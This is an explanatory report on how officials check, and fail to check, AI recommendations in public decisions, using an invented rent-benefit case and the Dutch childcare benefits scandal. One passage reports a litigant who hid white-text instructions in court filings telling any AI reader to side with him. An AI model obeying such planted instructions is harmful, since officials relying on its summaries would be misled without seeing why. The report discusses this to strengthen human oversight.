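# Human Verification and Rejection of AI Recommendations in Public Decisions

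## What does it mean for a public body to keep a decision that AI helps to make?

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who receives a benefit or a visa, which premises an inspector visits, and whose file goes to a fraud team. Usually the system recommends and an official decides. The official should check the recommendation, notice when it is wrong, and feel free to reject it. If officials cannot do this, the public body may have little control over its decisions, even though it keeps the full legal power to make them. Whether they can depends on what they see, how long they have, and what happens to them if they reject a recommendation.

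### One claim, from application to appeal

In an invented example, a cleaner named Mrs Hale applies to her council for help with the rent. To qualify, she must earn less than £1,600 a month. She uploads payslips, bank statements and a letter from her employer explaining that £400 of last month's pay was arrears for earlier work. The scheme's rules count arrears in the month when the claimant earned them. Without the arrears, Mrs Hale earned £1,350 last month.

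The council bought its claims system from a software company. Under the EU's AI Act, the company is the *provider*, which develops or markets the system, and the council is the *deployer*, which uses it. The system reads Mrs Hale's documents, adds what it finds in tax and housing records, and produces a half-page summary. The summary gives her income as £1,750 and leaves out the employer's letter. The system also produces a fraud-risk score and a draft letter of refusal. An *AI recommendation* is any such output that an official should consider before deciding, whether a score, flag, ranking, summary or draft.

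The *reviewer* is the official who checks the recommendation and accepts or rejects it. Mrs Hale's reviewer has everything on one screen and can approve with a click. He could also open the uploaded files and work out her income himself. That would be *independent verification*, which means checking a recommendation against evidence and reasoning that do not come from the system that made it. Rereading the summary would not count, since the omission is in the summary. If he found the employer's letter, he would still need *authority to reject*, which means the legal power and the practical freedom to decide against a recommendation or to stop using the system. A council takes away much of that practical freedom, though not the legal power, if it allows four minutes per claim and demands a written justification only from reviewers who disagree with the recommendation.

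The official approves the refusal. Mrs Hale receives a notice giving the reason (income above the limit) and the deadline for an appeal. She asks the council to look again, and a second official opens the same summary and confirms the decision. At the tribunal, a judge reads the employer's letter and removes the £400 from the income calculation. By then she owes four months' rent. Both officials could have corrected the mistake, but neither had checked the documents.

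The reviewer was responsible for a finding about Mrs Hale's income, but in four minutes he could check only whether the summary read sensibly. The difference between what an official is responsible for deciding and what that official can check is the *verification gap*. *Automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, makes the gap more dangerous, but even a perfectly sceptical reviewer would face it without the files or the time.

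### How a signed decision can still be automated

Data protection law separates decision support, where a system informs a person who then decides, from a *solely automated decision*, in which no person plays a meaningful part. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a social security system that works out from a person's profile whether they get a benefit and how much. Mrs Hale's refusal carries a signature, but that alone does not show that a person played a meaningful part in the decision. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London local government, calls for review that is "more than a token gesture", and four minutes with a summary may not meet that standard.

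An automated decision is also easy to miss when a person makes a later one. The ICO's draft *What is ADM?* (2026) describes a hospital where an algorithm sorts incoming patients by urgency. If no person plays a meaningful part in the sorting, it is an automated decision, whatever the doctors decide later. Similarly, if the fraud score alone had frozen Mrs Hale's claim for six weeks, nobody would have signed the decision to freeze it.

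Officials use the same tool differently even when the rules give them the same role. In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas describes a tool that Polish job centres used to sort unemployed people into profiles. Its designers meant it to advise clerks, who would make the final choice. Many clerks, though, treated the profile it assigned as final. Others treated the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis, and some adjusted it to match what the unemployed person expected.

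An official has *formal control* of a decision when rules and signatures confer it, and *actual control* when they can change the outcome for their own reasons. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that give reviewers only formal control, because they lack the time, evidence, expertise, authority or incentive to judge independently. The paper makes an argument and does not measure how common such arrangements are, but the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that when such an arrangement fails, the overseer can become the scapegoat for choices that designers or managers made. The official named on Mrs Hale's refusal could be blamed in this way for a summary they did not design.

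It would help if the two kinds of control left different traces, but the easiest statistic to collect does not separate them. Suppose the council's system makes 1,000 recommendations in a month and 50 are wrong. Reviewers reject 30, of which 20 were wrong and 10 were correct. Then:

- the *override rate*, the share of all recommendations that reviewers reject, is 30 in 1,000, or 3%;
- the *detection rate*, the share of wrong recommendations that they reject, is 20 in 50, or 40%;
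- the *false rejection rate*, the share of correct recommendations that they reject, is 10 in 950, or about 1%.

A neighbouring council whose reviewers reject 30 correct recommendations and miss every wrong one also has an override rate of 3%. To tell the two councils apart, somebody has to know which recommendations were wrong. One way to do this is to mix *seeded errors*, recommendations known to be wrong, into test cases and see whether reviewers find them.

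### The senses of sovereignty

Most talk of "AI sovereignty" concerns countries. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, define it as a range of strategies to strengthen a country's capacity to make independent decisions about critical AI infrastructure. Governments want this for security, for economic advantage, for systems that fit local language and law, and for influence over international rules. The report concludes that control of the whole chain, from minerals and chips to models and applications, is out of reach for almost any country, and recommends spreading dependence across suppliers and partners instead. (Its publishers, the think tanks Brookings and CEPS, both disclose Google, Meta and Microsoft among their donors, and say that donations did not influence the findings.)

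National control of the AI would not have helped Mrs Hale, because a council can use a model built and hosted in its own country and still show its reviewers a summary that omits the crucial letter. Dependence on a supplier matters to her case only where it stops the council from inspecting or changing the system. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of 72 works on the subject, similarly distinguishes possessing technology from being able to revise a commitment to it. An inventory of national assets does not show who can revise the decision to deploy a system, and a regulator may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them.

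Sovereignty can also mean citizens' control over those who hold power. According to Tran, Mügge found in a 2024 study that EU debate on AI has generally given this less weight than jurisdictional independence and competitiveness. Relying less on foreign platforms may strengthen European firms and public institutions without giving workers or communities any more say. Similarly, a public body can control its own decisions without being controlled by citizens, and even a council with excellent reviewers could accurately apply a cruel rule.

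The institution that decides the claim stands between the country and the citizen. *Decision sovereignty* is a public body's actual control over how an AI-assisted decision is prepared, made and revised. Control over preparation is especially important because the error in Mrs Hale's case entered before any official saw the file.

The main legal texts use plainer terms than "sovereignty". The EU AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires "human oversight" of high-risk systems, including the ability to disregard or override an output. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* refers to "meaningful human involvement" and lets people obtain "human intervention" in significant decisions made without it. Describing what these provisions protect as "sovereignty" is an interpretation. The term fits in one respect, because a power to override does little for an institution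 that cannot tell when to use it. But it also stretches the texts, because Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the UK safeguards serve the person affected by the decision. Neither provision aims to preserve an institution's control for its own sake.

### The Chancellor Trap

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026), a preprint that combines Chinese administrative history with a small statistical test, makes a much more ambitious case for the language of sovereignty. It separates *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the capacity to process the information on which a decision rests. The right can stay in place while the capacity moves, without anyone planning it, to whoever selects the evidence, drafts the options and sets the measures of good performance. A ruler, or a benefits officer, cannot read everything, so somebody else prepares the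 file. Approving a polished draft takes less work than rebuilding the record behind it, so approval becomes the sensible habit, and after a while the person with the right to decide no longer has an independent view of the case.

Niu's closest parallel comes from the Ming dynasty. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power himself, which also left him with the paperwork. A Grand Secretariat began reading incoming documents and attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each. Only the emperor could approve the reply or write another, in vermilion ink. According to the dynasty's official history, which Niu quotes, he approved whatever the secretaries proposed. Niu finds the same result, reached by other means, in earlier dynasties. Under the Tang, court officials who carried documents came to control which reports reached the emperor first. Under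 the Qin, a chancellor presented a deer at court, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer. Mrs Hale's claim contains mild versions of all three: a refusal ready to sign, a summary that left out a letter, and extra work for the reviewer who disagrees.

One reply is that ministers everywhere sign what civil servants draft, and nobody concludes that they have stopped governing. Niu accepts that people in a complex society must depend on others' knowledge, and holds that this dependence stays legitimate as long as the person who depends can audit it. The disagreement is therefore about whether the decider can still realistically check the preparer's work. We can't settle that for AI from history, because an emperor who approves every slip may be controlled by his secretaries or may simply have good ones.

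Niu looked for signs of the mechanism in data from ten advanced industrial democracies between 2016 and 2024, testing whether a country became less likely to appear in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, as it digitised its administration. Niu measured digitisation by the previous year's score on the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates the scope and sophistication of a government's online services. The model compares each country only with itself in other years and allows for a time trend common to all countries.

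| Outcome | Coefficient on online services | Standard error | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded incident in the year (linear model) | −1.004 | 0.498 | 80, in ten countries |
| Any recorded incident in the year (conditional logit) | −6.337 | 3.190 | 48, in six countries |
| Incidents per million inhabitants (logged) | −0.018 | 0.124 | 80, in ten countries |

If the index uses its usual scale of 0 to 1, the linear model implies that a rise of 0.1 is associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of any recorded incident. The logit has a smaller sample because it can use only countries that had both years with an incident and years without one. Niu interprets the pattern as a threshold: digitised administrations absorb failures before the public sees them, but once some incidents become visible, the rate of incidents hardly changes.

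The statistical evidence is weak. Both estimates for "any incident" are about two standard errors from zero and come from very few countries, and Niu calls the analysis a plausibility probe. The United Nations publishes its index only every two years, so the 80 rows contain fewer than 80 separate readings of it. Niu says the last model covers only country-years with a recorded incident, but it has as many observations as the full panel, which cannot be right if any country-years had no recorded incident.

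A bigger problem is that the regression measures neither the shift of control inside an office nor the failures expected to follow from it. The index measures online services, and a government can have excellent ones without using AI to draft decisions. The outcome is any AI incident in the country, so a driverless-car crash counts as much as a wrongly refused benefit.

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the incident database as neither complete nor representative, because its entries depend on media reports, almost all in English. It adds that such data typically reflect how incidents are reported more than how often they occur. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that incident databases also overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies and organisations. Comparing each country with itself over nine years corrects for a constant language bias, but not for changes in press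 interest. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a case reaches a database only if somebody recognises the harm as an AI failure and the record then reaches somebody who reports it. Its example of a likely omission is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country, where no claimant can afford to pursue the case and no journalist covers it. Mrs Hale's £400 would go unrecorded in much the same way. This gives some support to Niu's premise that administrative failures go unseen, but it also makes the database poor evidence that digitisation hides them.

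Niu concedes that an administration that corrects all its errors and one that conceals them leave the same clean record. Similarly, a low override rate fits both a good system and an inattentive office. The paper discusses Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for raising debts against welfare recipients, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Both arose in highly digitised states, and both show that serious harm can build up for a long time with little public notice. They don't show how often this happens, since Niu could choose only cases that eventually came to light.

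### Why public decisions raise the stakes

A public body shares some of these problems with a shop that uses AI to recommend refunds, but the public body exercises power that a legislature lent it. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) cites the American rule that when Congress delegates authority to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's action. Legal systems differ in the detail, but Mrs Hale's council, too, may refuse her only under rules made by somebody with authority. If a supplier chooses which documents go into a summary, and that choice in practice determines who gets help with the rent, then the supplier has gained part of that power without any legislature entrusting it to them.

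Public bodies also owe people reasons for their decisions. A claimant can contest a refusal only if the stated reason is the real one, and an official can defend that reason only after checking it. The same paper suggests requiring AI systems to give reasons for their decisions, which would help people understand them. That would not have been enough here, because Mrs Hale's notice gave a clear reason that was wrong by £400.

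A benefits claimant cannot take her claim to another council. A business that treats customers badly may lose them and so learn that something is wrong, but a benefits office keeps its claimants however it treats them. Claimants can only complain or appeal, and the ICO warns that people in financially precarious situations may be less able to understand or challenge a decision. Many people hurt by a wrong recommendation will never reach a tribunal, so the reviewer's check before the notice goes out may be the only one they get.

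## When is a reviewer's check independent of the AI?

Both officials who handled Mrs Hale's claim checked that the summary's figures supported a refusal. But a check can catch an error only if its result could differ from the recommendation, which depends on the information the reviewer uses.

### The conditions

To check independently, the reviewer needs the original record, a second way to reach an answer from that record, the competence to decide the case without the system, and enough time to do so. The reviewer must also not be prone to the same errors as the system.

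For Mrs Hale, the original record is the set of documents she uploaded. Opening them is not always enough, because a person and a machine can receive different content from the same document. *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, an opinion piece by Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner, describes a litigant in Connecticut who hid white text on a white background in his court filings. Most of it was instructions for any AI system reading the document to agree with him. The trick failed because the court was not using AI to decide the filing. But an official who relied on an AI summary of such a file could open the original, see an ordinary page, and not know what had influenced the summary.

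A second route is a way of reaching the answer without using the AI's recommendation. Hopkins describes another court case, in which AI-generated transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had neither made nor certified them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies when they compared the two, and then contacted the transcriber. Rereading the false transcript would not have exposed it. In Mrs Hale's case the second route is short, because the reviewer only has to add up the payslips, read the letter and apply the arrears rule.

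Competence is a separate condition because a reviewer who had never heard of the arrears rule could read the letter and still count the £400. Drawing on research into how groups solve problems, Fok and Weld (2023) note in *In Search of Verifiability* that somebody who cannot solve a problem may still know enough to recognise a correct solution when a colleague demonstrates it. That is sufficient for a sum or a maze. An official usually needs to know more, because few recommendations come with a demonstration and whoever rejects one must then decide the case. Competence may also fade as people use a system. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people relied more over time on tools that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors.

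Each of these steps also takes time, which Mrs Hale's reviewer did not have.

The condition about shared errors is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the system gets 5% of eligibility decisions wrong, and so does an official working alone. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in 0.25% of cases. If the official works from the system's defective summary, both could be wrong in the same 5%. Checking the file does not always prevent shared errors. If the council's manual misstates the arrears rule, and the supplier built the system from the manual, a diligent reviewer who recalculates the claim by the manual will confirm the error. A second AI system may not help either if it comes from the same supplier or received the same incomplete documents.

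### Why plausibility is not enough

A reviewer judges whether a recommendation is plausible by checking that it is internally consistent and resembles correct answers they have seen before. Mrs Hale's refusal passed both checks. Omissions are especially hard to catch this way because they create no contradiction.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that generative systems make this substitution more tempting. A search engine leaves the reader to judge several documents, while a language model returns one fluent answer, which can make the reader feel they know something without having judged it. The argument is conceptual and rests partly on the contested view that language models track patterns in text and form no model of the world. A reviewer doesn't need to settle that dispute, because a system's good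 and bad summaries may read equally well however well it understands a claim. Improving the system probably removes the absurd errors first and leaves the plausible ones.

Reading the system's own explanation has a similar weakness. If Mrs Hale's reviewer had asked why the system put her income at £1,750, the explanation might have been that the payslip shows £1,750. That is true, but it again leaves out the letter. He would have learned how the system reached its figure, when he needed to know whether the figure was right. The explanation could have helped only if it led him to check something outside it.

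### Checking five kinds of output

What counts as going outside depends on the kind of output. A *rule calculation* is the simplest because the reviewer can recompute it, but he needs to check the inputs and the rule as well as the arithmetic. The council's system correctly compared £1,750 with £1,600, so a reviewer who repeated only that step would have agreed with it. He would have needed to start from the documents to find the mistake.

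To check a *factual finding*, the reviewer consults the source. Fok and Weld give the example of a system that names Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted article that says he was born in Ulm. Reading that sentence is enough to check the answer. Findings of absence are harder to check. A single line in a letter can prove that Mrs Hale received arrears, but a reviewer who wants to confirm that she received none has to look through everything.

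A *generated summary* presents findings and implies that nothing else in the file matters. Many reviewers would naturally check each sentence of the summary against its source. That catches inventions but not omissions, since every sentence in Mrs Hale's summary could have had a genuine payslip behind it. To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the full file and ask of each document whether it should have changed the result. This takes much of the time that the summary was meant to save.

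One case cannot prove a *risk score* right or wrong. If a score of 0.3 means that three in ten such files contain an error, any single file with that score may or may not contain one. Fok and Weld give the example of two identical loan applications that receive the same prediction, after which one borrower repays and the other defaults. A reviewer can still establish whether a particular file contains an error, but the institution has to test the score itself. Staff who don't know the scores should decide several hundred files in full, all with scores near 0.3, and the institution should then check whether about three in ten contain errors. The test should cover different groups of claimants separately. It also needs some randomly chosen low-scoring files to reveal errors the model misses.

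A *discretionary judgement*, such as whether Mrs Hale's hardship justifies an extra payment, may have no demonstrably correct answer. The reviewer can check the facts and then work through the case independently, preferably writing down a provisional decision before opening the recommendation, because in several studies that Fok and Weld review, explanations anchored people who saw them before forming a view. A difference between the two decisions does not alone show which is wrong, but it gives the reviewer two sets of reasons to compare. Fok and Weld also discuss systems that present evidence for and against several options without recommending any. These systems leave the decision to the official, though they still select the evidence.

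### What Dutch reviewers could see

The Dutch benefits service, Toeslagen, then part of the tax authority, used a risk model from April 2013 to November 2019 to choose which applications for rent and childcare benefit its staff would examine. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament dated 26 November, describes the model. Each month the model scored every pending award from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error, and the average score was 0.05. It was trained on past files that staff had judged correct or incorrect, using indicators such as income, number of children and the distance between home and nursery. Staff examined as many of the highest-scoring files as they had capacity for, and the model did not decide who was entitled to what.

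According to the letter, these reviewers did not know why a file had reached them or what its score was. They tested the claim against the legal requirements and asked the claimant for documents. In one respect they were better placed than Mrs Hale's reviewer, because they had no score, summary or draft refusal to rely on. They did know that something had singled the file out, and the letter does not say how they interpreted this. However, according to a later letter in the records of the Tweede Kamer (2023), the Dutch lower house, the service discovered in 2022 that scores had been added to the assessments of a separate screening team, which looked at signs of misuse and helped to start group investigations.

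Reviewers who never saw the score still stopped benefits that people were entitled to. The November letter admits that staff wrongly corrected benefits when claimants did not send papers or the service failed to record them properly. The Ministerie van Financiën's second letter (2021), sent on 8 December, says that until October 2019 the service applied the law so strictly that a parent who had not paid a small part of their own contribution could lose the whole benefit. A reviewer might therefore establish the facts correctly and still make a decision for which the state later paid compensation.

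An official study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), examined what reviewers had done. The model had selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit, and staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. The researchers sampled 600 of the childcare files. Reviewers had requested documents in 448, and in 221 of those the claimant had not replied in full. The law required a reminder before the service could stop a benefit, but only 71 of the 221 received one. Among the 100 sampled files where the service stopped the benefit, 88 claimants had not replied in full and six received a reminder. In such cases the reviewer had an incomplete record and treated the missing information as a reason to decide against the claimant.

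Of the 600 claimants, 67 objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded. People who contest a decision are not a random sample, so this does not mean that two-thirds of all the decisions were wrong. The study deliberately did not decide the files again, so it cannot be used to calculate a detection rate either. It found no sign that reviewers treated files selected by the model more harshly than files selected by other methods. This comparison is sounder for childcare than for rent benefit, where the comparison group was unsuitable. The finding suggests that much of the harm came from how the office examined claims in general.

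Reviewers could not check the selection. Selection itself meant that new claimants sometimes waited months for a first payment, and existing claimants waited for any increase they had asked for. One indicator raised the score of people without Dutch nationality, and the data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. In late 2019, the service examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month and found too many single parents, families with incomes below €20,000 and people without Dutch nationality. An official with one file could not have seen this pattern. According to the December letter, an individual score reveals little, and the model's output becomes clear only across a larger group.

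Even the aggregate figures need care, because the reviewers' conclusions went back into the model as examples of correct and incorrect claims. If an official stopped a valid benefit because of a lost document, the model could learn to associate similar families with invalid claims and select more of them, and some of those families would lose documents too. The reviewers' errors and the model's were therefore no longer separate, so the 60 to 70% of files that ended in a reduction are not independent evidence that the model worked.

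Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) says that racial profiling was part of the model's design, and that tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud as a result. The data protection authority's finding supports the first claim. The second probably blames the model too much. The model selected more than 80,000 people, of whom the 2024 study counts about 5,500 whom the state has recognised as victims of the scandal. Other parents came under suspicion by different routes, including the group investigations.

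### When explanations help

Telling the Dutch reviewers why the model had picked each file probably would not have helped them decide. An explanation such as "The nursery is far from the home" may accurately describe why a file scored high, but it does not show whether the parent paid the nursery. A note that there was no proof of payment for March would have given the reviewer something to look for.

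Fok and Weld's theory is based on this difference. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that how faithfully it describes the system's reasoning matters much less. To support this, they tabulate 29 experimental comparisons, in tasks from fraud detection to trivia quizzes, and check whether people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 24 comparisons, the explanation did not enable verification. Most of these explanations listed or highlighted the features that had influenced the prediction. People with AI outperformed both in only three of these comparisons, and in those three they did equally well without the explanation. In the remaining five comparisons, the explanation enabled verification, and people with AI outperformed both every time.

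The split is suspiciously neat, since Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and already knew the studies' results. They also set a high bar. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments to measure how much information explanations added to what people already had. In one, on detecting deceptive text, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. In the other, on judging whether a text was positive or negative, explanations added almost nothing that readers had missed. So an explanation may be of some use without proving anything, if it gives people information they don't already have.

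*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the related idea that people check an AI's answer when checking takes little effort compared with doing the task themselves. In five controlled studies with 731 participants, people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its path drawn on the maze. In small and medium mazes, seeing the path did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 grids, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers, because tracing a path takes far less effort than finding one. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to check and helped less. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance, which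 suggests that people were partly choosing how much effort to spend.

Maze tasks overstate how much explanations help people catch errors. Whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path would find the error. A summary that omits a letter has no such visible sign of error. A benefits office should therefore ask for explanations that would look wrong if the recommendation were wrong, such as a calculation with each figure linked to its document and a list of the documents that the system did not use.

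Written explanations from language models often fail this test. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined trials in which the AI suggested a different answer from the participant's first choice. Among participants without experience of AI, those who read a text explanation switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. The explanation persuaded them but did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Experienced participants were more discerning, but they still switched 36.9% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 51.1% when it was right. These results also show that forming one's own view first, though sensible, offers limited protection.

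*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), an experiment at Australia's national science agency, provides the most direct comparison for office work. In it, 162 members of the public judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. The researchers made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third read a language model's explanation. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's averages for accuracy and acceptance, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, and do not appear in the paper itself.

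| What participants saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Detection rate (derived) | False rejection rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so a manager who looked only at accuracy and speed would choose the explanation. But participants who saw the explanation missed well over half of the wrong answers. They also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than the other groups did, and felt just as confident in their own judgements. The difference in accuracy was largest for answers that summarised or listed several points, where participants who saw the full article did significantly better than those who saw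 the explanation. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, what participants saw did not significantly affect their accuracy.

The experiment tested explanations under unfavourable conditions. The researchers prompted the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, although some explanations still contained objections. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer, but the same model had generated both the answer and the check. Irons and colleagues suggest that an explanation setting out the case on each side might do better. The participants were also lay people with little at stake. But a supplier could easily build a "check this for me" button that works in much the same way, and officials would have no obvious way to know.

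### When review makes decisions worse

A reviewer who catches errors also introduces some. Whether review helps on balance depends on the system's error rate *e*, the reviewers' detection rate *d*, and their false rejection rate *f*.

Assume that each case has only two possible outcomes, such as grant or refuse, so that rejecting a recommendation reverses it. A share *e* of recommendations are wrong. Reviewers reject a share *d* of these and so correct them, which leaves *e*(1 − *d*) as errors. The other recommendations, a share 1 − *e*, are right, but reviewers reject a share *f* of them and turn them into errors. That adds (1 − *e*)*f*. Altogether:

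final error = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if *e·d*, the errors that reviewers remove, exceeds (1 − *e*)·*f*, the errors they add.

If reviewers catch 60% of wrong recommendations and reject 5% of correct ones, their effect on the error rate depends on how often the system is wrong. In 1,000 cases from a system that is wrong 10% of the time, they correct 60 of its 100 errors and turn 45 of its 900 correct recommendations into errors. That leaves 85 errors, so the error rate falls from 10% to 8.5%. If the system is wrong only 2% of the time, reviewers with the same catch and rejection rates correct 12 of its 20 errors but turn 49 of its 980 correct recommendations into errors, and the error rate rises from 2% to 5.7%. The break-even error rate is *f*/(*d* + *f*), where *d* is the share of wrong recommendations they catch and *f* is the share of correct ones they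 reject. For these reviewers it is about 7.7%, and below that their review adds more errors than it removes.

The same arithmetic changes the ranking in the Australian experiment. When 30% of answers were wrong, people with the full article ended up with the fewest errors and people with the model's explanation ended up with the most. If only 5% of answers were wrong and the derived rates stayed the same, people with the full article would end up with errors in about 10% of cases, and people with the explanation in just under 5%. The explanation would lead to fewer errors because its readers rejected almost nothing, which is nearly the same as having no review. The rates would probably change in practice, since people may search differently when errors are rare, and how often real reviewers catch errors has to be measured.

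The assumption of two outcomes also matters because, if the council must set an amount, a reviewer can rightly reject £1,750 and replace it with another wrong figure. Fok and Weld's example has 1,000 possible answers and an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Two people, Avery and Blake, can tell perfectly whether the AI is right, and they solve the problem themselves when it is not. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. The formula would predict no errors for either of them, but with the AI's help Avery is right 82% of the time and Blake 55%. On the other hand, if an office has a colleague look at the full file after a rejection, some false rejections will take up staff time without producing a wrong decision.

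The formula also gives every error the same weight. An office that wrongly pays £400 can often recover the money, while Mrs Hale could lose her home if she is wrongly refused. A council might reasonably accept more errors in total if fewer of them were wrong refusals. To do that, it would need to measure *d* and *f* separately for recommendations to grant and to refuse.

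## What gives a reviewer real authority to reject a recommendation?

Suppose Mrs Hale's reviewer had opened the employer's letter and worked out that she qualified. He would have known the recommendation was wrong, but whether she got help with her rent would still have depended on what the council let him do about it.

### Four powers

A reviewer's most basic power is to decide a single case differently from the system's recommendation. The law usually gives the decision to the council, which then has to delegate it to particular staff. The council also has to buy software that lets those staff use this power, for example by entering a different income figure instead of only approving the recommendation. If a manager must countersign every rejection, the manager holds the power and the reviewer can only ask. When the reviewer holds it and rejects a recommended refusal, Mrs Hale gets her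 award on the usual day and may never learn what the system recommended. A reviewer can also reject a recommendation to grant, and the claimant then needs a reason that she can contest.

Often a reviewer suspects a mistake but can't prove it, so he needs the power to delay the decision while he asks for another document. A team leader can grant this, but it is worth little if the case counts against the reviewer's processing target while he waits. Delay also hurts the claimant, who still has rent to pay, so someone who controls the budget has to authorise interim payments, and the delay needs a deadline. Poland's electronic check of health insurance, e-WUŚ, sets a deadline but leaves the patient to find the evidence. According to GISWatch, which reports on human rights and the internet, a patient who disagrees with the system's result has to say so in writing and produce proof of cover, usually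 payslips, within two weeks. This usually works well, but less so for migrants without a national ID number and homeless people without documents.

If the reviewer finds five summaries in a week that omit an employer's letter, correcting those five claims does not fix the underlying fault. He needs the power to refer a suspected pattern to someone who can check many claims and must answer him by a fixed date. Only the head of the service can require a colleague to do this. Until the answer comes, other claimants keep receiving refusals based on the same kind of summary. In the meantime, a careful council would use the full file to decide every claim that includes an employer's letter. It would then reopen earlier refusals without waiting for claimants to ask, because most of them would not know anything had gone wrong.

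The power to suspend the system belongs to whoever is responsible for the whole service. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about American federal agencies, argues that somebody must be able to suspend deployment, require more review and accept responsibility for failures, and that agencies should choose that person before they deploy anything. The effect of suspension on citizens depends on the system. If the council switches off a fraud score, it can still pay claims, though it may miss some fraud. If it switches off the software that prepares every claim, and no longer has the staff to prepare them by hand, thousands of people wait for the money to pay their rent. A director in that position would be reluctant to suspend the system despite having the legal power to do so.

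A public body can also gather expert advice without giving the experts any of these powers. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades for GCSEs and A-levels, the main school exams at 16 and 18, based on each school's past performance. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the effect fell disproportionately on disadvantaged students. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

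These facts show that the advisory group could not protect a student with a wrong grade unless Ofqual chose to listen to it. They are not enough on their own to establish that Ofqual acted improperly, because advisers can rarely overrule the body they advise and a teacher's prediction does not prove what grade a student deserved.

### Discretion that an official may not give away

Administrative law dealt with a similar problem long before AI. In England and other common-law countries, when a statute gives an official a choice, that official has to make it. A court can set the decision aside if the official merely followed the orders of someone who had no legal say in it, which lawyers call acting under dictation. It can also do so if the official applied a policy so rigidly that nothing about the case could have changed the result, known as fettering discretion. Officials may take advice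 and follow a policy in ordinary cases. They may even agree with every recommendation they receive, as long as they remain willing to consider whether a case is different.

Suppose the council has discretion to make an extra payment to tenants in serious hardship, and the system recommends against one for Mrs Hale. An official who reads her file and agrees has used that discretion, but one who follows the recommendation because they think staff must has surrendered it, in effect to the supplier. If a manager forbids staff to pay anyone below a certain score, the council has replaced a choice with a rigid rule. The courts developed these principles for human superiors and written policies, so applying them to software takes a further argument. That argument doesn't seem difficult, since the statute still gives the choice to the official.

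The principle would have helped Mrs Hale less with her original claim. The scheme's rules fix the month in which arrears count, so the official had no discretion to surrender and just got her income wrong. The principle also helps only after the decision, and only if the claimant can show how the official reached it, which is hard when the record shows only a click on "approve". Statutes on automated decisions deal more directly with a reviewer's authority, but they too apply in offices where rejecting a recommendation may be much harder than accepting it.

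### How rejection becomes the harder choice

The UK Home Office uses the Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool to recommend migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, describes documents the group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. The training materials refer to recommendations about deportations, immigration bail conditions, and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens apply to stay in the UK after Brexit. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have more time to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one.

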